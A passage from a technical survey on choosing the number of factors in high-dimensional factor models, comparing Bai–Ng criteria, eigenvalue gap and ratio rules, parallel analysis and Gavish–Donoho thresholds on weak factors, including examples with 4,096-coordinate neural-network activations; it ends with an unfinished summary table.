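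A factor can be weak because its loadings are small everywhere or because it loads on few columns. In a table with 4,096 columns, a factor with α = 0.5 might have a loading of 1/8 on every column, or a loading of 1 on 64 columns and 0 on the others. The squared loadings add up to 64 in both cases, so the two factors produce the same eigenvalue.

Freyaldenhoven (2019), in *A Generalized Factor Model with Local Factors*, calls a factor local if it affects only a subset of the columns. One of his examples is a law that applies only to large firms, whose number may grow more slowly than the total number of firms. Share returns show a similar pattern. Uematsu and Yamagata (2019), in *Estimation of Weak Factor Models*, regressed the returns of 451 companies on five well-known factors. The market factor was statistically significant for 446 of them, but each of the other four was significant for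 only 62 to 126.

The exponent α describes how a factor's squared loadings grow as the table gets wider, so a researcher with one network, and therefore one table, can't determine it. Squared loadings that add up to 64 in 4,096 columns fit N^0.5, which would make the factor weak, but they also fit N/64, which would make it strong. Barigozzi and Hallin (2024) raise a more basic objection in *The Dynamic, the Static, and the Weak Factor Models*, showing that factors with α below 1 are incompatible with exchangeable columns, meaning columns whose order carries no information. If each new column is as likely as any earlier one to respond to a factor, the squared loadings must add up in proportion to N.

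For a single table, the signal-to-noise ratio s is more useful than the exponent. For a factor of variance 1, s is the sum of the factor's squared loadings divided by the noise variance σ². If the noise is independent and has the same variance in every column, the factor's eigenvalue in the true covariance matrix is σ²(1 + s), and every direction that contains only noise has an eigenvalue of σ².

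### Simulated factors are often strong

In the base case of Bai and Ng's simulations, the common part and the noise have equal variance, so five factors in 100 columns share a total variance of 100σ². Each factor contributes about 20 times the noise variance of a single column (s = 20). With 1,000 columns, s rises to 200. Adding columns in this design strengthens every factor, so good results on wide tables provide little evidence about how the criteria perform when factors are weak.

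The noisier 100 by 100 tables come closer to the problem because s is only 10. ICp2 missed more than one of the five factors in them on average. The eigenvalue rule puts ICp2's cutoff in such a table at roughly nine times the noise variance. The average factor is just above this cutoff, but the five vary in strength by chance, so the weakest often fall below it.

### The detection limit

To determine how weak a factor can be before it disappears into the noise, we need to distinguish two kinds of eigenvalue. Population eigenvalues belong to the true covariance matrix, which we could know exactly only with an unlimited number of rows. Sample eigenvalues are calculated from the T rows we have.

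Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, studied large tables in which all but a few population eigenvalues equal σ². They found a sharp threshold:

σ²(1 + √(N/T))

If no population eigenvalue exceeds this value, the largest sample eigenvalue converges to the noise edge, σ²(1 + √(N/T))², just as it would if there were no factors at all. If a factor's population eigenvalue is above the threshold, its sample eigenvalue separates from the edge and converges to

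σ²(1 + s)(1 + N/(Ts))

The last bracket is always greater than 1, so the sample eigenvalue is larger than the factor's variance. In a table with as many rows as columns, the detection limit is 2σ² and the noise edge is 4σ². A factor with a population eigenvalue of 1.9σ² leaves the largest sample eigenvalue at 4σ², while one at 3σ² raises it to 4.5σ².

Baik and colleagues proved this for complex-valued Gaussian data and conjectured that the same threshold holds for real data. Baik and Silverstein established the limits of the sample eigenvalues without assuming Gaussian data in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*. In *Limits of spiked random matrices I*, Bloemendal and Virág (2010) worked out, for real data with one factor, how the largest eigenvalue fluctuates near the threshold.

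Crossing the threshold makes a factor visible, but its estimated direction can still be wrong. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* gives a formula, due to Johnstone and Lu, for the angle between the leading estimated direction and the true one. In the notation used here, the squared cosine of the angle converges to

(s² − N/T) / (s² + sN/T)

At the detection limit, s equals √(N/T), so the squared cosine is zero and the estimated direction is at right angles to the true one. The squared cosine approaches 1 as s grows. Onatski describes the estimate as lying on a cone around the true direction. The cone is narrow for a strong factor and widens as the factor weakens. Below the detection limit, the estimate points in a random direction. In his simulations, the theory worked well even in a table of 40 columns and 20 rows.

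### The gap between detection and ICp2

ICp2 keeps a factor only if it explains a large enough share of the variance left by earlier factors. When T is much larger than N, the factor's eigenvalue must exceed about ln N times the average remaining eigenvalue. That average is close to the noise variance σ² if nearly all the remaining variance is noise. The following values for a model with 4,096 coordinates are calculated from the formulas assuming independent noise, not measured from a network.

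| Tokens (T) | Detection limit, population eigenvalue | Noise edge, sample eigenvalue | ICp2 cutoff, as a multiple of the average remaining eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 2.00σ² | 4.00σ² | 16.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.20σ² | 1.45σ² | 8.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.06σ² | 1.13σ² | 8.34 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.02σ² | 1.04σ² | 8.31 |

With a million tokens, a factor becomes detectable when its eigenvalue reaches about 1.06σ², but ICp2 excludes it until the eigenvalue reaches about 8.3σ². More tokens cannot close this gap. They make the noise eigenvalues more nearly equal, which lowers the detection limit toward σ², but with N fixed, ICp2's cutoff approaches 8.31σ².

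The factors in between are real by assumption, and some are easy to estimate. The next table describes single factors of different sizes in a data matrix with 4,096 columns and a million rows. The fourth column of the table shows how well a researcher can recover the factor's value at each token. This figure is (s² − N/T)/(s² + s), which comes from swapping the roles of rows and columns in the angle formula.

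| Population eigenvalue | Sample eigenvalue | Angle between estimated and true direction | Squared correlation of estimated and true factor values | Does ICp2 keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05σ² | 1.13σ² | About 90° | About 0 | No |
| 1.1σ² | 1.15σ² | 41° | 0.05 | No |
| 2σ² | 2.01σ² | 5° | 0.50 | No |
| 5σ² | 5.01σ² | 2° | 0.80 | No |
| 9σ² | 9.00σ² | 1.4° | 0.89 | Yes |

ICp2 leaves out a factor with an eigenvalue of 5σ², even though that eigenvalue is far above the noise edge and the factor's estimated direction is only two degrees from the true one.

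Having many weak factors makes the problem worse, because each one adds to the remaining variance and raises the cutoff for the others. Suppose 400 factors each have an eigenvalue of 6σ², and the other 3,696 directions contain only noise. The average eigenvalue is then 1.49σ², and the cutoff rises to 12.4σ². With kmax set to 1,000, ICp2 would select no factors, even though the 400 account for 39% of the total variance.

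Adding unrelated columns to a table can also make a criterion miss a factor. A factor that affects six columns, with loadings equal to the standard deviation of the noise, has a population eigenvalue of 7σ². In a table of 512 columns and a million rows, ICp2's cutoff is about 6.2σ², so the criterion keeps the factor. If the researcher adds 3,584 columns that the factor does not affect, its eigenvalue stays the same but the cutoff rises to 8.3σ², and the criterion drops it. Freyaldenhoven cites earlier simulations by Boivin and Ng in which adding noisy series made the principal-component estimates of the factors worse, and he gives a similar explanation, that the extra series make the factors more local.

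The eigenvalue rule suggests that ICp2 could find any factor with α above zero if the table were wide enough, because N^α eventually outgrows ln N. The 2002 theorem doesn't cover such factors, and a network's width is fixed, so this result offers little help in practice. Lowering the penalty would help more. Multiplying it by about 0.14 would bring the cutoff down to the noise edge in the million-token table, and the consistency theorem permits any positive multiplier.

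A high cutoff also helps when noise is correlated. Correlated noise can produce eigenvalues well above the noise edge, and a criterion that counted everything above that edge would then overestimate the number of factors. All the calculations above assume that noise is independent and equally large in every column, so an eigenvalue of 5σ² is strong evidence of a factor only if that assumption holds.

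### What economists have proved about weak factors

Most of the theory concerns how well principal components estimate weak factors when the researcher knows how many there are. At α = 0 the estimates are inconsistent, meaning they don't converge to the truth however large the table becomes. Onatski's 2007 result assumed independent Gaussian noise, but the version published in the *Journal of Econometrics* (Onatski 2012) allows noise correlated across both rows and columns.

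For factors with α above zero, the results are more encouraging. Bai and Ng (2021), in *Approximate Factor Models with Weaker Loadings*, prove that principal components can still recover the space the factors span. The average squared error in the factor values is of the order of

1/N^α + (N^(1−α)/T)²

so weaker factors need more rows, and the estimates converge more slowly. When factors differ in strength, the weakest one determines how fast the error in the whole space shrinks. Individual loadings converge to their true values whenever α is above zero, while the proof for individual factor values needs α above 1/3. (As before, these are the true values only up to a rotation of the factors.)

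Standard errors require further assumptions. Bai and Ng's proof that the estimates follow a normal distribution in large tables assumes that α is above 1/2 and that √T/N^α approaches zero, among other conditions on the table's shape. For a million tokens and 4,096 coordinates, this ratio is 0.24 if the factor is strong but 15.6 if α = 0.5. The condition on this ratio is needed because part of the error in the loadings can depend on N alone. Extra rows reduce the sampling error but not this part, so standard errors from a very tall table may be too small.

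Choi and Yuan (2024), in *High Dimensional Factor Analysis with Weak Factors*, extend consistency and normality to every α between 0 and 1, under conditions on how the noise is correlated. *Does Principal Component Analysis Preserve the Sparsity in Sparse Weak Factor Models?* (2023) shows that, under its assumptions, an estimated loading has the same large-sample distribution for weak factors as for strong ones.

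Uematsu and Yamagata replace principal components with a method designed for local factors. In their model, the k-th factor has nonzero loadings on N^(α_k) of the N columns. They minimize the squared residuals plus a penalty on the absolute size of the loadings, which sets many loadings to exactly zero. A second round of estimation identifies the columns each factor affects, and counting them gives an estimate of the exponent α_k. In simulations with 1,000 rows, 1,000 columns and two factors with exponents 0.8 and 0.5, the error in the loadings was about a tenth of that from principal components. In the stock returns of S&P 500 companies, the first factor was consistently close to strong, while the exponents of the second to fourth varied between 0.65 and 0.90.

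Fewer results concern the number of weak factors, and Bai and Ng's 2021 theorems assume that number is known. Uematsu and Yamagata prove that Onatski's earlier rule, which is based on a sufficiently large drop between neighboring eigenvalues, counts sparse weak factors consistently under two conditions. The largest exponent must be less than twice the smallest, and the table must have enough rows for the weakest factor's eigenvalue to grow.

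They also compared this rule with BIC3, from the 2002 paper, and with the growth ratio, which is based on the sharpest drop in the eigenvalues. The table shows the average number of factors estimated in 1,000 by 1,000 matrices with two true factors and noise correlated across both rows and columns.

| Exponents of the two factors | Onatski's rule | Growth ratio | BIC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 2.02 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
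| 0.8 and 0.5 | 2.02 | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 and 0.4 | 2.02 | 1.59 | 1.01 |

BIC3 almost always missed one of the factors in the last row. Uematsu and Yamagata report that another of the 2002 criteria mostly did worse than BIC3. The rule based on drops between eigenvalues also needed large tables. With 100 rows and 1,000 columns, its estimate averaged only 1.14 factors for the same pair of exponents.

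Freyaldenhoven questions whether a count should include every factor. He proves that the eigenvalue of a factor affecting about N^α columns grows at the rate N^α, so factors of many different strengths produce a smooth decline in the eigenvalues instead of a gap. He finds such a decline in 94 American economic series, and one of the 2002 criteria puts its cutoff in the middle of it. His estimators count the factors whose strength exceeds a threshold the researcher chooses. They use the eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues, because a local factor's eigenvector is concentrated on a few columns.

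The appropriate threshold depends on the purpose. Freyaldenhoven shows, for example, that shocks to one sector can noticeably affect the growth of an economy of n firms if the number of firms in the sector grows faster than √n. Onatski's 2012 paper instead estimates the number of factors for which principal components work reasonably well.

### Is it harmless to miss a weak factor?

A factor too weak to pass ICp2's cutoff may also be too weak to estimate, in which case leaving it out does no harm. Onatski (2013), in *Asymptotic Analysis of the Squared Estimation Error in Misspecified Factor Models*, partly supports this defense of ICp2. When factors are weak, the number of factors that gives the most accurate estimate of the common component, the part of the data that the factors explain, can be smaller than the true number.

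The reason is that an extra component brings in both signal and noise. It recovers the variance due to the factor but also adds the noise that lies in the same direction. For independent Gaussian noise, Onatski's result implies that keeping a factor improves the estimate only if

s > 1 + N/T + 3N/(Ts)

In one of his simulated tables, which had three weak factors and 100 rows and columns, the estimate of the common component was most accurate with two factors, but its squared error was still 69% of the component's variance. He also analyzed the monthly returns of 284 American shares from 2001 to 2012, assuming three factors were present. Estimating the third factor cancelled the whole benefit of estimating the second. For returns from 1989 to 2000, estimating three factors was better than estimating two.

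But this argument justifies a much lower cutoff than ICp2's. With 4,096 columns and a million rows, Onatski's condition holds once s exceeds 1.02, which corresponds to a population eigenvalue of about 2σ². ICp2 drops factors with eigenvalues between 2σ² and 8.3σ², even though keeping them would make the estimate of the common component more accurate. Onatski notes that the 2002 criteria minimize the error of this estimate in large tables when factors are strong, but not when they are weak.

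Researchers can also shrink a component instead of keeping it in full or dropping it. *Optimal Shrinkage of Eigenvalues in the Spiked Covariance Model* (2013) studies covariance matrix estimators that shrink each sample eigenvalue individually to account for its upward bias and for the error in the direction of its eigenvector.

The reply is even weaker for someone who wants directions rather than factor values. Economists often use factors to forecast, so they need an accurate value for each month, and their tables may have about as many rows as columns. In a 100 by 100 table, a single factor at ICp2's cutoff has an estimated direction about 22 degrees from the true one, and a factor below the cutoff would be at least that inaccurate. In the million-token table, the corresponding angle is less than 2 degrees. A factor with an eigenvalue of 2σ² has noisy values at individual tokens, because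 half the variance along its direction is noise, but averaging over a million tokens locates the direction to within about 5 degrees. An interpretability researcher who dropped this factor would lose a direction they could inspect or steer along. These angles again depend on equal, independent noise. If some columns are noisier than others, part of the error in the direction may remain however many tokens the researcher collects.

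How much this matters depends on the size of the directions of interest. ICp2's cutoff in the million-token table is 0.2% of the remaining variance. Truth directions accounted for 0.5% to 1% of activation variance on three tasks, and a component that large would pass the cutoff, provided it lined up with the direction of interest. The criterion is more likely to miss influences that are rare or affect few coordinates.

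Freyaldenhoven notes that a factor the model leaves out becomes part of the idiosyncratic component, where it makes columns correlate with one another. A researcher who treats that component as pure noise will underestimate how much structure it contains.

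## How do other rules for counting factors differ?

ICp2 can drop a factor whose eigenvalue is several times larger than any that noise would produce, because its cutoff comes from a penalty formula and not from an estimate of how large noise eigenvalues get. Statisticians have proposed many other rules. Some place the cutoff at the gap after the last factor's eigenvalue, some compare the data with artificial noise, and some keep the number of components that best reconstructs or predicts the table.

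These rules don't all count the same thing. In *Deterministic parallel analysis*, Dobriban and Owen (2017) write that a researcher looking for new interpretable factors wants every factor that can be distinguished from noise, while one who only wants to remove noise from a table may do best with fewer.

The rules can be compared on the earlier worked example, which had 100 columns, 200 rows and eigenvalues of 20, 10, 7 and 4, followed by 96 smaller ones that add up to 59, the largest of them 1.8. ICp2 selected three factors and ICp1 selected four.

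### Gaps between eigenvalues

Onatski (2010), in *Determining the Number of Factors from Empirical Distribution of Eigenvalues*, proved that the largest noise eigenvalues cluster around a single point, even when the noise is substantially correlated, while the factors' eigenvalues grow without limit. Neighboring noise eigenvalues therefore lie close together, and the last factor stands well above them. His rule selects the largest k, up to a chosen maximum, for which

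μ_k − μ_(k+1) ≥ δ

He estimates δ from the data. Near the top of the noise, eigenvalues fall roughly in proportion to the 2/3 power of their rank. The researcher fits a line to the five eigenvalues just beyond the maximum number of factors, plotted against that power, and sets δ to twice the absolute value of the slope. The researcher then counts the factors, refits the line just beyond the new count, and repeats until the count stops changing.

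In the worked example, the drops after the first four eigenvalues are 10, 3, 3 and 2.2. Independent noise in a table of this size and variance typically has gaps of about 0.1 between its top eigenvalues, so any δ between 0.1 and 2.2 gives four factors.

An earlier version of the rule, in Onatski's 2005 working paper of the same title, estimates the noise edge directly. It extrapolates upward from two eigenvalues that are safely inside the noise, then counts the eigenvalues that exceed the estimated edge by a small margin. Onatski's proof allows noise to correlate across columns but not across rows. He warns that the method breaks down when a few combinations of columns explain a disproportionate part of the noise, because those combinations look like factors. For US stock returns from 1983 to 2003, the method found eight factors, while Bai and Ng's 2002 criteria found three to six. Onatski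 suggests that the extra factors may be too weak or too narrow for those criteria to detect.

Ahn and Horenstein (2013), in *Eigenvalue Ratio Test for the Number of Factors*, use relative drops, which need no threshold. Their eigenvalue ratio is μ_k/μ_(k+1), and their growth ratio is

GR(k) = ln[V(k−1)/V(k)] / ln[V(k)/V(k+1)]

where V(k) is again the residual variance after k factors. The researcher selects the k with the highest ratio. In the worked example, both versions select four.

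| k | Eigenvalue ratio | Growth ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.61 |
| 4 | **2.22** | **2.12** |

The eigenvalue ratio is only slightly larger at k = 4 than at k = 1. If the first eigenvalue were 25 instead of 20, the eigenvalue ratio would select one factor and the growth ratio would still select four. At 30, both would select one. The other three factors are the same in these variants, but the sharpest drop now comes after the first eigenvalue. Ratio rules are therefore prone to undercount when one factor dominates, or more generally when factors differ greatly in strength, as they did in some of Uematsu and Yamagata's simulations.

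Eigenvalues alone may not be enough to count weak factors in moderately sized tables. In a simulated market where the ratio of the table's dimensions stayed at one half, *Iterative detection of global factors near the BBP phase transition* (2026) used an iterative method to recover the true number of factors with about 400 assets. Rules based only on eigenvalues needed much larger tables. One of them, a significance test by Onatski that differs from his 2010 rule, still missed the true number with 800 assets.

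### Parallel analysis

The psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965 to compare the data with noise that the researcher generates. Parallel analysis works as follows:

1. Compute the eigenvalues of the real table.
2. Generate many tables of the same shape whose columns have the same variances as the real ones but are independent of each other.
3. Compare the largest real eigenvalue with the largest eigenvalues of the artificial tables. If it exceeds, say, 95% of them, keep the first factor.
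4. Compare the second with the second, the third with the third, and stop at the first failure.

Horn used the average of the artificial eigenvalues, and later users used a high percentile instead. Buja and Eyuboglu's popular 1992 version shuffles the entries within each column of the real table instead of drawing new numbers. Shuffling breaks the links between columns but keeps each column's values, so the researcher doesn't have to assume a normal distribution. If the real eigenvalue must exceed those from all of 19 shuffled tables, a table of pure noise yields a false factor about 5% of the time.

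Shuffling assumes that the noise in a column has the same variance in every row. Suppose a table of 200 rows and 100 columns contains only noise, and one row's noise has ten times the standard deviation of the others. That row produces an eigenvalue of about 50σ², where σ² is the ordinary noise variance. Shuffling spreads its large entries over all 200 rows, so the largest eigenvalue of the shuffled tables falls to roughly 4σ² or 5σ². Parallel analysis would then count that row's noise as a factor.

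Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2020), in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips*, solve this problem by keeping every entry in place and randomly flipping its sign. The loud row stays loud in the artificial tables, so the method no longer counts it as a factor. The flips also destroy the pattern of signs that links a real factor's columns. They prove that the method limits false positives in tables of any size, and that in large tables it finds the factors above the noise even when every entry has its own noise variance. The noise must still be independent across entries and symmetric around zero.

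A researcher can also compare every real eigenvalue with the largest artificial one. Hong and Cape (2026), in *Network Signflip Parallel Analysis for Selecting the Embedding Dimension*, do this for networks of people or web pages. They recommend running as many random trials as is practical and using a percentile between 95 and 100. In their simulated network of 2,000 nodes and three communities, the method correctly selected two dimensions. As with the three languages in the earlier example, the correct number was one fewer than the number of groups.

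Dobriban and Owen replace the random tables with a deterministic calculation. They argue that parallel analysis works because it estimates the noise edge, which their version computes directly from the column variances using random matrix theory. When all columns have the same variance, the threshold is the noise edge given earlier, with that variance in place of σ². They prove that in large tables the rule keeps exactly the factors that rise above the noise. The proof requires noise that is independent across rows and columns, moments of slightly more than the eighth order, and factors that spread over many columns. In their timing tests, the deterministic version ran 10 to 15 times faster than permutation with 20 shuffles.

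Every column in the worked example has variance 1, so the threshold is 2.91 and the rule selects four factors. A stricter estimate of the edge uses only the noise. If the noise is independent, with the same variance in every row and column, the average of the 96 small eigenvalues estimates that variance as 0.61, which puts the edge at 1.79. The fifth eigenvalue, 1.8, is just above this edge, so using it as the threshold would select five factors. In large tables of normal noise, the top eigenvalue exceeds the theoretical edge about one time in six. Dobriban and Owen suggest ignoring any factor whose singular value isn't at least 5% above the edge, which is equivalent to about 10% for eigenvalues. This raises the threshold to 1.97, which selects four factors.

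### How one large factor hides smaller ones

The column variances in parallel analysis include the variance that the factors contribute. A very large factor therefore raises both the noise estimate and the threshold for the other factors, an effect Dobriban calls shadowing.

If the first eigenvalue in the worked example were 60 instead of 20, and that factor were spread evenly over the columns, each column's variance would rise from 1 to 1.4 and the deterministic threshold from 2.91 to 4.08. The fourth factor, whose eigenvalue is 4, would then not be counted. If the first eigenvalue were 170, the threshold would be 7.29 and the third factor would not be counted either. Shuffling and sign-flipping have the same weakness, because both preserve the size of the entries that the large first factor produced.

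Dobriban and Owen fix this problem with deflation, which removes factors one at a time. The researcher tests the largest factor, subtracts its estimated contribution from the table, recomputes the column variances and the threshold from what is left, and tests the next. With a first eigenvalue of 60, the threshold falls from 4.08 to 2.33 once the first factor is removed, and the fourth factor passes. ICp2 has a similar built-in safeguard because it measures each factor against the variance that earlier factors left unexplained.

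Dobriban and Owen simulated tables of 500 rows and 300 columns with two factors, keeping the smaller at strength 6 and raising the larger from 6 to 70. Without deflation, the rule began to miss the smaller factor when the larger reached about 30, and missed it consistently from 40. With deflation, the rule counted slightly more than two factors on average throughout, but its count varied more from table to table.

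Deflation can also accept too many factors. Each subtraction removes some noise along with the factor, which lowers the threshold for the next. In the original worked example, the thresholds are 2.91, 2.33, 2.04, 1.84 and 1.72 if the remaining variance is spread evenly over the columns. The fifth eigenvalue, 1.8, exceeds the last threshold, so deflation without a margin accepts a fifth factor that is probably noise.

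Dobriban and Owen compared the rules on 9,730 genetic markers from 1,043 people in 51 populations. Permutation selected 212 factors and the deterministic rule selected 122. Their thresholds were close together, but many eigenvalues lay between them. Deflation selected 1,042 factors, which was every component in the data. Dobriban and Owen then raised the threshold so that a factor counts only if subtracting it improves the estimate of the signal, and this version selected four. Four may be too few, because at least the first eight components visibly separated groups of people.

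### Rules that aim for accuracy

The stricter threshold draws on a result of Gavish and Donoho. *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (2013) asks which components to keep if the goal is to recover the signal in a noisy matrix with the least squared error. For a square matrix with n rows and independent noise of standard deviation σ in every entry, the answer is to keep singular values above (4/√3)√n σ, or about 2.31√n σ, while the noise edge is at 2√n σ. When the ratio of the shorter side to the longer is β, the constant becomes

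λ*(β) = √(2(β + 1) + 8β / ((β + 1) + √(β² + 14β + 1)))

and n is the length of the longer side. The paper proves that a threshold near the noise edge is never the better choice for this purpose in large matrices.

The formula is Onatski's condition for when an extra factor improves the estimate of the common component, rewritten in terms of the observed eigenvalue. For a million rows and 4,096 columns, it gives a cutoff of 2.02σ², which lies between the noise edge and ICp2's much higher cutoff. In the worked example, the cutoff is 2.41, so the rule selects four factors.

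This formula requires the noise variance, which isn't trivial to estimate. One common estimate divides the median of the small eigenvalues by the median that theory predicts for noise of variance 1. In Wang and Jiang's simulations, this estimate and two similar ones clearly failed when about half of the noise directions had twice the variance of the others.

A recovery threshold counts linear dimensions, which can exceed the number of quantities that vary. *Beyond Explained Variance* (Marchetti, 2026) applied the Gavish–Donoho rule to nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth. The three largest singular values were 24.36, 12.2 and 4.63, and the threshold was 4.75, so the rule kept two components. Marchetti argues that the teeth lie along a ring and that each can be described by one number, its position on the ring. A ring spans two linear dimensions, so keeping two components is consistent with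 having only one quantity that varies.

Cross-validation avoids formulas for the noise by testing predictions on data held back from the fit. Holding back whole rows doesn't work for principal components, because the researcher needs a row's own entries to compute its factor values, and the fit then improves with every extra component. Owen and Perry (2009), in *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization*, hold back a block of rows and columns together. They divide the table into four parts, with the held-out block A at the top left, B to its right, C below it and D diagonally opposite. For each k, they reduce D to its first k components, D_k, and predict

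Â = B D_k⁺ C

where D_k⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a version of the matrix inverse that also works for matrices without a true inverse. In the smallest case, B = 6, C = 4 and D = 12, so the prediction for A is 6 × 4/12 = 2, which is exactly right if one factor generated the table without noise. The researcher repeats this for many blocks and selects the k with the smallest total error.

Owen and Wang (2015), in *Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis*, adapt the method to noise whose variance differs between columns. They also aim to recover the signal, so the method should leave out a real factor that is too weak to help with prediction. Applying the method to the worked example would require the table, since the eigenvalues don't determine how well one block predicts another.

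### Correlated noise

So far, almost every rule gives four factors for the worked example, as ICp1 does. A small amount of correlated noise is enough to make their answers differ. Suppose the noise in ten of the 100 columns has pairwise correlations of 0.3, and the total noise variance stays the same. The true number of common factors is still four, but by the formulas for large tables, the correlated noise in these ten columns produces an eigenvalue of about 2.7, while the other noise eigenvalues run from about 1.7 downward.

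| Rule | Independent noise | Ten columns with correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| ICp2 | 3 | 3 |
| ICp1 | 4 | 4 |
| Onatski's difference rule | 4 | 5 |
| Eigenvalue ratio | 4 | 1 |
| Growth ratio | 4 | 1 |
| Noise edge with 5% margin | 4 | 5 |
| Deterministic parallel analysis | 4 | 4 |
| The same with deflation and 5% margin | 4 | 5 |
| Gavish–Donoho threshold | 4 | 5 |

The sensitive rules count the correlated group as a factor. Onatski's rule tolerates correlation that raises many noise eigenvalues together, but here only one is well above the rest. The ratio rules count only one factor, because the new eigenvalue fills the gap after the fourth factor and the sharpest remaining drop comes after the first. ICp1 and ICp2 exclude the group because their cutoffs are high. Deterministic parallel analysis gives the right answer partly by luck, since the four factors raise its threshold to 2.91,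 just enough to exclude the group.

Whether five is the wrong count depends on the purpose. An economist looking for influences on the whole economy would treat the group as noise, while a researcher looking for any shared structure might want to count it. Block cross-validation would probably count it too in a large enough table, because the correlated columns help predict one another.

### Dependence between rows

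Successive rows often resemble each other, as months do in economic data. If the noise carries over from row to row, the table contains less independent information than its length suggests, and the noise eigenvalues spread out. Shuffling each column removes this carryover, so the shuffled tables have too low a noise edge. Suppose half of each noise value carries over to the next row in a table of a million rows and 4,096 columns. The noise edge rises from 1.13σ² to about 1.17σ², and a couple of hundred noise eigenvalues lie above the old edge. A permutation or sign-flip test would count all of them as factors, as would a formula that assumes independent rows. ICp2 would not count them because its cutoff is much higher.

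The Gavish–Donoho cutoff of 2.02σ² would also work despite this much dependence in a table with this many rows per column, but not in one with fewer. Cross-validation can be unreliable if neighboring rows fall on both sides of the split, so it is safer to hold out long runs of consecutive rows than random rows.

Persistence in the factors has different effects. Ammon and colleagues show that a factor that follows a random walk, adding an independent shock at each step, has an eigenvalue of order N × T, compared with N for a factor without a trend. The 2002 criteria still count both kinds of factor. A ratio rule may not, because the ratio between their eigenvalues grows like T, while the ratio between the smaller of these eigenvalues and the noise grows like N. In a table with far more rows than columns, the largest ratio would come right after the trending factors.

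### Heavy tails and mixed strengths

A few extreme values can make a rule count a false factor or miss a real one. In a noise table with 200 rows and 100 columns, a single entry 30 standard deviations from zero raises the variance of its column to about 5.5σ². The largest eigenvalue can't be smaller than the largest column variance, so it exceeds the ordinary noise edge of 2.9σ², and a rule that assumes equal variances would count that entry as a factor. Permutation prevents this error because every shuffled table also contains the extreme entry. But the threshold for the first factor is then at least 5.5σ², so permutation misses a real factor with an eigenvalue of 4σ². Standardizing the columns removes this problem, but not the more general one of many moderately extreme values.

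In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals*, Jha (2026) replaces each entry by its rank within its column and applies permutation to the ranks. An extreme entry then counts for barely more than the next largest. Jha compared this method, Rank PA, with eight others on simulated tables of 2,000 rows, with noise drawn from either a normal distribution or Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom. The t distribution has no finite moments of order five or higher, which violates the assumptions of Bai and Ng and those of Dobriban and Owen. The next table gives the share of simulated tables with 400 columns in which each method found the right number of factors.

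| Factor strength | Noise | True r | Rank PA | Permutation | Deterministic | With deflation | Bai and Ng's IC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | Normal | 48 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Student's t | 12 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | Normal | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | Student's t | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
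| Mixture of 1 and 6 | Normal | 12 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Mixture of 1 and 6 | Normal | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Mixture of 1 and 6 | Student's t | 12 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |

Bai and Ng's criterion failed on weak factors and succeeded on strong ones, as the theory of weak factors predicts. Permutation failed on mixtures, which shadowing would explain. The deterministic rules failed under heavy tails even when the factors were strong. Rank PA did best overall, but it never found the right number of factors in the 24-factor mixture with normal noise, where the deterministic rule succeeded 86% of the time.

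Some of these scores may be misleading. Bai and Ng's three criteria scored zero in every setting with 24 or more factors, even when the factors were very strong, and a kmax below 24 would produce this pattern. Jha also reports near-zero accuracy for sign-flipping in almost every setting. With independent normal noise, random signs and shuffling should give similar thresholds, so the problem may be the implementation rather than the method. The accuracies also don't show whether the failed methods counted too many factors or too few.

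In an older comparison, *Model selection for factor analysis*, Choi and Jeong (2019) also concluded from extensive simulations that it is difficult to say which criterion performs best. They advise researchers to consult several, including ICp2, BIC3, Onatski's rule and the ratio rules. The criteria disagreed considerably on two standard sets of American economic data, with some evidence for five factors in one and five to seven in the other.

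### When the number of factors grows

Bai and Ng's theorem assumes that the number of factors, r, stays fixed as the table grows, but in practice larger tables often seem to have more factors. Li, Li and Shi (2013), in *Determining the Number of Factors When the Number of Factors Can Increase*, cite studies that found eight factors in 172 financial series and twelve in 279 financial and economic series combined. They prove that criteria like Bai and Ng's (2002) remain consistent if r grows slowly enough and the penalty is large enough. Their proof requires the maximum number of factors to grow more slowly than N^(1/16), where N is the number of columns, so doubling that maximum takes more than 65,536 times as many columns. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary.

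A growing r also makes kmax harder to choose, because a low value excludes the right answer and a high one makes overcounting more likely. Li and colleagues run the criterion for every kmax from 1 to 40 and take the most frequent answer. In one simulated table with 100 columns, 60 rows and seven factors, the most frequent answer was seven. PCp1 returned kmax itself when kmax was below seven, seven for every kmax from 7 to 16, and larger numbers when kmax was above 16.

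They also let r grow with the logarithm of the table's size. With 2,000 columns, 60 rows, 11 factors and well-behaved noise, the estimates from all six criteria averaged 11. Counting was harder in noisier tables with uneven variances. With 100 columns, 60 rows and six factors, PCp1 still averaged about six, but ICp1 averaged three and ICp2 averaged one.

The theorems for some other rules allow more factors. Jha's proof for Rank PA lets r grow almost as fast as the cube root of the number of rows, which is about 12 for 2,000 rows. Dobriban and Owen's theorem for the deterministic rule lets r grow almost in proportion to the number of rows if the factors have enough finite moments and aren't too strong, but their theorem for deflation assumes a fixed r. Jha's simulations suggest that the number of columns matters too. With 48 strong factors and normal noise, permutation found the correct number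 of factors in 11% to 18% of tables with 200 columns and in 96% of those with 400.

The table below gives the likely direction of error for each rule, based on the proofs, simulations and calculations above.

| Rule | What it estimates | Main assumption | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
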